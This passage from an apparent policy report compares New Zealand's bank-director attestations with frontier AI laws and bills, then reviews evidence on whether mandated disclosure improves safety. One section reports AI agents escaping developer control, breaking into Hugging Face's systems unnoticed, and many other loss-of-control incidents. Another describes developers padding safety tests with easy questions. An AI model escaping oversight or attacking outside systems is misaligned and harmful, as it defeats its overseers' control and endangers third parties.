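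The first two statements dealt mostly with financial facts. ANZ had experienced finance staff and established procedures for preparing its accounts. Accounting standards set out how to measure most of the figures, and external auditors examined the year-end accounts. A director who doubted the reported profit could ask someone to trace it back to the records.

The fifth statement required the board to judge whether a whole set of systems was good enough. ANZ had not clearly defined what it needed to establish first, and it was unclear who was responsible for some of the work. Managers mostly said only that they knew of no failures, but the board stated publicly that the bank's systems were adequate and properly used. Nobody had done the tests needed to justify that stronger claim.

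Weak evidence for statement 5 also undermined the other statements. Using the unapproved capital method was a failure of risk control, which statement 5 covered. It also broke a condition of registration, which made statement 3 wrong, and it could have made the published capital figures inaccurate, affecting statements 1 and 2. ANZ prepared the financial and risk attestations separately, which made these connections harder to see.

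Deloitte rated ANZ's attestation system 3 out of 5, the same as in 2017, before the error was discovered. The scale measured how developed the bank's procedures were, so ANZ could get a middling score despite years of incorrect attestations. The review covered only one bank, but ANZ was not unusual in relying on negative assurance. The finding matters for AI because a developer's directors would mostly be signing something like statement 5, about safeguards and risk systems that have no equivalent of accounting standards.

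It took a regulatory penalty and two outside reviews to make ANZ improve. By 2022 it had dealt with the main recommendations, and RNZ (2022) quoted the Reserve Bank's new deputy governor, Christian Hawkesby, saying that the earlier complacency "is no more". The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2022) praised ANZ's shift to "show me, don't tell me" governance, although ANZ was still implementing some of the changes.

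### The retreat from the original design

The Reserve Bank had begun adding rules long before it penalised ANZ. Hunt's *A short history of prudential regulation and supervision at the Reserve Bank* describes the 2008 crisis as a watershed. The Reserve Bank limited banks' reliance on short-term funding in 2010 and raised capital requirements in 2013. It also expanded the confidential reporting that Brash had wanted to replace with public disclosure. In 2016 it started collecting extra data on large exposures, where public disclosure had replaced a limit twenty years earlier.

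In 2018 the Reserve Bank reduced the number of statements that directors had to sign to two a year, by dropping the full statements for the first and third quarters. It instead launched an online dashboard that shows key figures for locally incorporated banks side by side every quarter. Bascand expected the dashboard to appear within two months of the end of each quarter, compared with four months for the Reserve Bank's existing summary of bank data. The dashboard's figures are more recent and easier to compare, but directors do not attest to them. The Reserve Bank relies on banks to check the data and publishes any later corrections.

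The Reserve Bank also began to supervise more closely, and it now describes its approach as more active. It reviewed nine deposit takers (banks and other institutions, such as credit unions, that accept the public's savings) and found that all of them needed to improve their risk management, according to RegAlert's *RBNZ Risk Management Thematic Report* (2026). The weaknesses included internal checks that were not independent enough.

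The largest break with the original reasoning was deposit insurance. New Zealand had long refused to adopt it permanently because of moral hazard, but now protects up to NZ$100,000 per depositor. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Deposit Takers Standards* (2026) presents this protection and stricter regulation as a single package. If others share the cost when an institution fails, the regulator has to make sure each insured institution is sound and can't leave this to depositors.

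The Deposit Takers Act 2023 changes directors' responsibilities by giving each director an individual duty to exercise due diligence to ensure that the institution meets its prudential obligations, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Guidance Note Due Diligence Duty*. Under this duty, a court could ask whether a director took proper care to see that the bank followed the rules, even if every published statement was true.

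The draft standards of February 2026 would end public attestation by individual directors. Each larger institution would instead need a board-approved "disclosure statement policy". Buddle Findlay's *RBNZ Publishes Its Response To The Deposit Takers Core Standards Consultation*, a law firm's summary of the decisions behind the drafts, says that the policy must include internal controls for publishing the statements and make one or more senior people responsible for following those controls.

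Institutions with less than NZ$2 billion of assets would not have to publish disclosure statements. Their figures would appear only on the dashboard, with no regular audit, although the Reserve Bank could investigate them or order an audit in a particular case. Larger institutions would still publish outside assurance reports with their statements, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Disclosure Statements Standard Guidance Note* (2026).

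A separate draft standard deals with the IMF's complaint that directors had no benchmark for risk management. It would require a written risk strategy, a statement of how much risk the institution will accept, yearly reviews of both, and an independent function to check compliance. New Zealand would gain a common standard for risk systems just as its directors stopped signing public statements about them. It has never combined public attestation, a detailed standard to measure the attestation against, and regular checks of the evidence by a regulator.

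The New Zealand Banking Association's *Deposit Takers Standards* (2026) argues that boards are best placed to judge their own risks, much as the Reserve Bank did in 1996. It warns that highly specific duties could expand directors' liability and take time away from more important work. For example, it objects to one rule that would keep chief executives off board committees and another that would make the risk committee set the chief risk officer's objectives. These complaints about particular rules are reasonable, but ANZ's experience weakens the general claim that boards can be left to decide how much evidence they need.

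Interest.co.nz reports that the Reserve Bank plans to issue these standards by 31 May 2027 and that they would take effect on 1 December 2028. Bank directors will continue to sign the attestations until then.

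## What AI laws and bills require, and the record so far

New Zealand's bank directors have signed public statements about risk since 1996, but no frontier AI law yet requires anyone at a developer to sign one. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, the European Union has a code of practice, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. All five rely mainly on disclosure, and none sets a numerical limit on risk. They differ most in whether they require someone outside the company to check what it publishes.

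### Five sets of rules

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced much of the bill's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), and removed the prohibition. Illinois followed in July with a similar law and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

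All three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The EU's code supplements the binding AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must comply with the Act in some other way.

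The table draws on the texts of the laws and bills, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed. The information on Illinois penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

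| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois law | EU code, safety chapter | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | No |
| Fixed limit on risk | None | None | None | None; developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk | No number; verifiers judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
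| Published | Framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework; report on each new model; redacted audit and verifier reports |
| Sent only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
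| Outside examiner | None required | None required | Yearly auditor | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Who must sign | Nobody | Nobody | Lead auditor | Nobody | Lead auditor; verifier's lead partner |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

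The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but the amendments cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Signatures without officers

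None of the five laws and bills requires a named officer or director of the developer to attest to anything. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require signatures only from the examiners. New York and the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to register and name three contacts, whose only duty would be to answer officials' questions.

SB 53 requires a large developer to let its safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. A director who has read such a warning would find it hard to claim ignorance later, but the law does not require directors to investigate or to tell the public that they are satisfied.

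New York could go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules already require a company's chief executive and head of information security to sign a yearly filing on compliance. It is unsettled whether the department could use its power under the RAISE Act to require similar signatures for AI.

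### How a company's framework becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own safety rules in a frontier AI framework, publish the framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels that signal catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those levels, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. If a developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

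Larkfield, the invented developer, has a framework that requires a filter on any model scoring above 60 on a biology test. If a model scored 70 and Larkfield knowingly released it without the filter, Larkfield would break SB 53, even though the state did not choose the threshold of 60. But Larkfield could first raise the threshold to 80. It would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, and nobody would have to approve either. The law also sets no minimum standard for a framework. It requires Larkfield to describe its approach to each subject, so an honest description of a weak approach would satisfy it.

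The state has to find out about a breach before it can sue. SB 53 provides no inspectors and requires no audit, so the state depends on incident reports, employees who come forward, and outsiders who notice that a company's conduct doesn't match its framework. In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

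SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and revenue below $500 million must still publish a report on each model and report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### False statements made in good faith

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

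Larkfield's published score of 40 was false because the test software stopped too early. If nobody at the company had reason to suspect a fault, the exemption would probably protect the company. If an engineer had warned managers that every transcript broke off at ten minutes, the managers might still sincerely believe the score, but hardly reasonably. The New Zealand court that convicted Lombard Finance's directors made a similar distinction. New Zealand's banking law made directors prove their defence, but SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith.

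The exemption applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly but wrongly believes it is following its framework could still pay a penalty for failing to comply.

A defence of this kind is reasonable in a young field where careful tests can be wrong. Without it, lawyers would advise developers to publish as little as possible. But it favours companies that investigate little, because they will have fewer warnings in their files and outsiders will find it harder to show that their belief was unreasonable. An audit requirement would reduce that advantage.

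The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no general ban on false statements by developers about catastrophic risk, and its rules vary by document. In the reports on new models, it prohibits only statements that the developer knows are false. It also includes the same good-faith exemption, which has little effect here because people rarely make knowingly false statements in good faith. The bill is stricter about two documents that go to the government. A large developer could be fined for false information in its registration, and one of the largest developers could be fined for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report it must file after a verifier's assessment. Neither penalty requires proof that the developer knew.

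### What California left out

Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits and the publication of risk assessments for models that companies use internally, and set higher fines. Legislators removed all three provisions before passage. Amendments of 5 September 2025 made the last major changes and gave the act its present name and form (California Legislature, 2025).

Dropping the requirement to publish internal-use assessments may be the most important change, because developers often use their most capable models internally before selling them. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. A developer can choose a different schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

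Illinois restored the audit, and under the Senate's version the auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive records at the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. It must publish the report with redactions. Officials who ask for a copy also receive a redacted one, so they would have trouble telling whether the developer had hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

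### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a framework and a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would need a licensed verifier as well.

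Unlike the state laws, the bill would let an official set minimum requirements for frameworks. A verifier would then judge a developer's framework, safeguards and monitoring adequate only if the anticipated benefits of a model outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, which averages $20 billion a year. It could pass if its expected benefits were worth $50 billion a year, but would fail if they were worth $10 billion. The standard therefore permits more danger as models become more useful, while a prudential limit would hold the danger down. It also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who bears the harm. Verifiers would have to estimate both the benefits and the harm, though nobody can yet estimate the chance of catastrophe with much confidence.

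The bill's reporting rules are stronger than its standard. At least every six months, a verifier must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. Officials can demand the unredacted version. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough.

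The bill does not require a developer to carry out those recommendations, although later regulations might. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Anyone who wilfully defied such an order could face ten years in prison. If a developer ignored a recommendation but the risk was not both imminent and catastrophic, the government could do little beyond ordering further assessments and collecting fines for procedural failures.

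The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, which would give verifiers a reason to be careful. They would have much less reason to fear lawsuits, because the bill protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers, since no auditing firm could pay for a catastrophe, but it makes loss of the licence the main sanction.

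The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that licensing verifiers avoids writing detailed technical standards into law and uses specialists' expertise. Some in the industry have objected to the cost and intrusiveness of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft that preceded the bill.

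### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 mostly made existing practice compulsory. According to its preamble, the major developers had already published frameworks, but some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Developers may meet the model report requirement with the system cards they already publish at launch.

Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. A developer with separate documents can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put more cautious ones in the document the state can enforce. That would weaken the law's main mechanism, though a false statement about the voluntary policy could still be unlawful.

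In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach, saying that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and Midas argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model could. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule written by the company it binds, because the company can always explain what it meant, and no regulator approved the text or recorded what it was supposed to require.

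California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The public knows little about how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027.

The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems but, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody, so a lawyer could argue that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The FRONTIER Act would close the gap by requiring a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, whether or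 not anyone is injured.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page as the basis of the case: the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint,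 OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were cyberattacks.

A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Unlike the accusation of misleading the public, this claim does not depend on deception, so it could succeed against a developer that had told the truth about careless tests.

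SB 53 allows larger fines than the Unfair Competition Law, under which the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums. But fines are the only remedy SB 53 provides for breaking its safety and disclosure rules. The older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from misconduct, which may be why the state used them.

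OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested the state's allegations. The complaint's account of the monitoring failures is persuasive because much of it rests on OpenAI's own admissions, but whether those failures amount to a public nuisance is a new legal question.

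Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of incidents in which their models acted without human control. The nonprofits could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

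Prosecutors can also pursue an executive who has not signed an attestation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI over ChatGPT names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

### Changes in the companies' own policies

Anthropic loosened some of its promises while legislators were making frameworks enforceable. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or release more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued. It promised instead to publish a risk report every three to six months and to set public goals for its safety work.

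Readers can learn much more from a risk report than from a threshold, and outsiders can criticise the company's reasoning, as METR did with the February report. But a court would struggle to decide whether a risk report had been cautious enough, while it could fairly easily decide whether a company had released a model without a promised safeguard. Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less, and SB 53 had taken effect only weeks before Anthropic's change. The timing is suggestive at most, because Anthropic cited competition as its reason and its voluntary policy was separate from its SB 53 framework.

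OpenAI moved towards firmer rules for its own operations after the Hugging Face attack. It promised more isolated testing environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In November it announced that its frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that a model would need one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured safety arguments like those nuclear operators submit for their plants.

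The ban on internet access is a fixed limit that an auditor could check from network records. A safety case is closer to Anthropic's risk reports, because its value depends on how good the argument is and who is allowed to challenge it. OpenAI adopted both voluntarily, and California has no direct way to enforce them unless OpenAI writes them into its SB 53 framework.

### Is SB 53 worth having?

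SB 53's defenders can point out that California would probably have no law without it, given the veto of SB 1047. The law requires every large developer to publish what only some had published before, and it protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. Dougherty (2026) reports that state lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

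Those who want stricter rules object that developers write their own standards, nobody has to check their claims, and the largest fine is trivial. The events of 2026 support the second objection, since OpenAI had a published framework when hundreds of its agents escaped unnoticed. Opponents of state regulation complain that rules differ from state to state. That complaint is weaker now that the three laws share most of their wording, but Illinois's audits and New York's rulemaking could make them diverge again.

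The laws' wide adoption shows that disclosure is politically achievable. It is too early to show that disclosure has made any model safer, because one law is less than a year old and the others are not yet in force.

### Where the bills stand

As of December 2026, the state laws face a federal challenge. An executive order by President Trump directs agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the laws in California and New York could be targets. The order cannot repeal state laws, though Congress can override them. The June draft of a broader federal bill could have displaced all three, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

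The FRONTIER Act would do the same for rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the three state laws as the intended targets. California would lose SB 53 but gain federal audits, licensed verifiers and emergency powers. Its attorney general could opt in to enforce most of the federal rules. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

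Anthropic circulated a rival bill in Congress as a confidential draft until Politico published it in October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model without going to court first, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Anthropic's approach protects developers better from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a hearing could take longer than the emergency allows. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

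The FRONTIER Act would not preempt generally applicable state laws. So even if it preempted SB 53, California could still sue developers for unfair competition and public nuisance, the two claims it has brought against OpenAI.

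## Who acts on disclosures

A state law that makes an AI developer publish its risks can't make anyone read about them. People who would replace fixed limits with disclosure expect customers, investors and others to read and react, while people who would keep the limits doubt that enough of them will. Publication has sometimes improved safety in other industries, but in the two clearest cases, drinking water and mining, companies had to publish whether they had broken existing safety rules.

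### From a published fact to a safer model

Suppose a developer publishes a test in which its model answered one in five dangerous questions about growing viruses. For the disclosure to improve safety, someone has to read the result and recognise that 20% is high. That reader also needs a reason to care and a way to hurt the company, such as cancelling a contract, selling shares or suing. Managers then have to respond by improving the safeguards rather than choosing easier questions for the next test.

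This chain can break at any point. A hospital's purchasing manager might read the result but care only whether the model summarises patient records correctly. A virologist might care a great deal about the result but have no contract to cancel. Neither can do much if the published figure is wrong and they cannot check it.

Disclosure can also work even if hardly anyone reads the report. Managers may fix a problem before they publish because they expect a bad reaction, or because preparing the report makes them pay attention to the problem.

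### Banks in 107 countries

The broadest evidence on private monitoring comes from banking. In *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002) surveyed regulators in 107 countries, mostly in 1999. They scored each country on how far its rules encouraged private investors to monitor banks. A country scored higher if, for example, it required outside audits, made banks publish their risk-management procedures or had no explicit deposit insurance. They also scored the powers of official supervisors and compared both scores with how the banks had performed.

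Countries that scored higher on private monitoring had more bank lending relative to the size of their economies, and fewer bad loans. In a country like Bangladesh, where private monitoring and lending were both low, an increase of one standard deviation in private monitoring was associated with about 32% more lending. The power of supervisors was not strongly linked to either outcome.

But neither private monitoring nor supervisory power was significantly linked to the likelihood of a banking crisis, which Barth and colleagues called a puzzle. Fewer bad loans are a benefit, but the dispute over frontier AI is mainly about rare disasters, and the nearest equivalent in banking is a crisis. On crises, the study gives no support for relying on private monitoring and little for relying on powerful supervisors.

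The study also can't show what caused the better results, because it has data on each country's rules from only one point in time. The Minneapolis Fed's *Rethinking Bank Regulation*, a review of a later book by the same economists, points out that a corrupt government could cause both bad supervision and banking crises. The economists used statistical methods to reduce this problem but still described their findings as tentative. Countries with strong private monitoring did not tend to have weaker supervisors, so the study compares mixtures of the two and does not test one as a replacement for the other.

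### Did New Zealanders respond to risk?

New Zealand's savers had more reason than most to read disclosures, because the country had no deposit insurance. *New Zealand's Experiment with Prudential Regulation* (Wilson, 2009) reports on a survey conducted for the study in 2006, ten years after the regime began. The survey went to 10,000 households and drew 910 replies. About a third of respondents had looked at a bank's disclosure statement, and 29% did not know these statements existed. Only 23% knew they could lose some or all of their deposits if a bank collapsed. People with at least NZ$5,000 in the bank did no better than the rest.

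The survey's response rate was low, but people who choose to answer a survey about banks probably know at least as much about them as people who don't. McIntyre, Tripe and Zhuang (2009) also found little evidence that New Zealand's ordinary depositors met the conditions for disciplining banks.

Wilson then tested whether banks that reported more risk had to pay depositors more. He subtracted a market interest rate from each bank's three-month deposit rate and compared the difference with the risk figures in its disclosure statements. Some of these figures correlated with the difference, but the correlation was strongest before the statements came out. Depositors could not have reacted to figures they had not seen, so Wilson attributed the correlation to the self-discipline of managers and directors. Large lenders who learned about a bank's condition in other ways could have produced the same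 pattern. He found no sign that savers moved their money away from riskier banks.

Professional investors were more alert. Haworth, Gillies and Irrcher, in *Measuring Market Discipline in New Zealand*, compared the returns on bank bonds with those on government bonds. The gap widened when a bank's balance sheet showed more risk, as expected if bondholders were paying attention. They could not measure how depositors responded because they had no data on how much money people moved between banks.

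Studies of the finance companies, many of which collapsed between 2006 and 2010, disagree about whether riskier companies paid higher interest. Wilson found no link between the companies' published risks and the interest they paid, and blamed poor disclosures that were updated only once a year. His model for predicting trouble from the published figures correctly classified 74% of the sound companies but only half of the troubled ones, so even a diligent reader would have missed many failures. *Is there market discipline for New Zealand non-bank financial institutions?* found that riskier companies did pay higher rates, but that investors did not accept lower rates from companies that disclosed more, so companies had little financial reason to publish more than the law required.

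Investors could also demand a higher rate and still be underpaid for the risk. Hosking (2006) reported in *Finance company rates about right* that economists at the bank Westpac thought finance companies' rates were about right on average but out of line at the top and bottom of the sector. The merchant bank Bancorp was more pessimistic after seven companies had failed in about 18 months. According to the NZ Herald, Bancorp estimated that more than half of the money invested in finance-company debentures (loans from investors) was with firms that had a one-in-six chance of failing within three years. It estimated that perhaps only half of the total was earning enough to justify the risk.

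A higher interest rate compensates investors for risk, but it reduces the risk only if the extra cost persuades the company to lend more carefully. Investors could likewise demand a higher return from a reckless AI developer, but the bystanders it endangers would not be compensated.

### Water suppliers that had to report to customers

In 1996 the US Congress required local water suppliers to tell their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards. The first reports appeared in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers serving up to 500 people only had to provide the report on request. Larger suppliers had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to customers. Researchers could therefore compare suppliers above and below each threshold, before and after the rule.

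Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts. Those large enough to have to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, assembled records for 46,900 suppliers nationwide from 1990 to 2001 and paired suppliers that had to publish with similar ones that did not. Publication reduced health-related violations by about a third, and the improvement lasted until the data ended. It was unclear whether mailing the report or posting it online helped further. The main effect disappeared in one version of the analysis that excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so the larger suppliers may account for much of it.

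Customers probably did not cause the improvement by taking their business elsewhere, because almost every supplier was a local monopoly. Baker and colleagues estimate that households drink at most about 3% of the water they buy, so a supplier would lose little even if everyone drank only bottled water. Political pressure is possible, but suppliers' responses did not vary consistently with their customers' income, race or politics. The researchers think that having to report each year most likely led suppliers to learn and improve their procedures, though they could not observe those procedures directly. Suppliers already knew about their violations, having reported them to the government for years, but the new reports may have made managers take the violations more seriously.

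This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that disclosure can help without an attentive public. But water suppliers had standard tests, legal limits for many contaminants, and well-understood ways to fix most problems. A developer that finds signs of deception in its model may not know how serious the problem is or how to fix it.

Reporting a score can also tempt a company to improve the score without improving safety. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work in Massachusetts, which found that water suppliers had sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations. Suppose a supplier breaks the rules if more than 5% of its samples contain bacteria, and three of its first 50 (6%) do. If it takes 20 more samples from taps it expects to be clean, and they are, the figure falls to about 4%, but the water is no safer. Suppliers face this temptation even if only a regulator sees the results,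 and publication may add to it. An AI developer could similarly improve its score by adding easy questions to a safety test.

The national study could not rule out this kind of sampling, because checking would have required paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. It did test for another trick, adding extra chlorine. Chlorine kills microbes but creates chemicals that may cause cancer, so a supplier could reduce one kind of violation by risking another. The study found no increase in violations involving those chemicals, although such violations were rare and the rules did not yet cover some of the chemicals.

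### Mine-safety records that were already public

Mining shows that where a company publishes a fact matters. Since 2000, the US mine-safety agency had posted every mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector issued an order over an imminent danger, the owner also had to file a separate report within four business days.

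Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners had no such duty. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%, but labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%. Public anger after the disaster probably does not explain the difference, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine.

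The facts in the financial reports were also on the agency's website, usually sooner. But few people visited the website, and it listed mines one by one, so investors had to work out which ones belonged to the same company. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after a company reported an imminent-danger order. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their ownership more than twice as much when the order appeared in a financial filing as when it appeared only on the website. Funds that promised socially responsible investment reacted most strongly, which suggests that some investors cared about safety as well as profit.

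A regulator could copy this method by requiring listed AI developers to disclose serious incidents and failed safety tests in their financial reports. Even a small fall in share price could matter, since 0.41% of a company worth $1 trillion is $4.1 billion. But mine investors also had reason to fear that a citation would lead inspectors to impose fines or close the mine. SB 53's fines are too small to worry investors in a large AI developer.

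### Customers, investors and insurers

An AI developer's business customers can lose money if its model makes mistakes or leaks their data. They can switch to a rival or demand safeguards before they sign a contract, and large buyers such as government departments can set standards for everyone who wants to sell to them. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that such purchasing rules can supplement regulation. It also notes that some AI providers have promised to cover customers' losses without limit to keep sales up. Such a promise gives the provider a strong reason to prevent those losses, but the customer less reason to read about the risks. Neither has the same financial reason to worry about a model that helps someone else make a weapon.

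Investors can lose what they put in. They can sell their shares, vote against directors or sue if the company misled them. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so many more people can now react to what it discloses. Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for how an investor values a risky project:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a new model has an expected return of $30 billion with a standard deviation of $20 billion, and λ is 0.5. The model is then worth $20 billion to the investor. A $3 billion safeguard against expensive product failures might halve the standard deviation to $10 billion, which would raise the value to $22 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that protected only strangers who could never sue would leave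 the standard deviation unchanged and lower the value to $17 billion. A well-informed investor who cared only about money would welcome the first safeguard and oppose the second.

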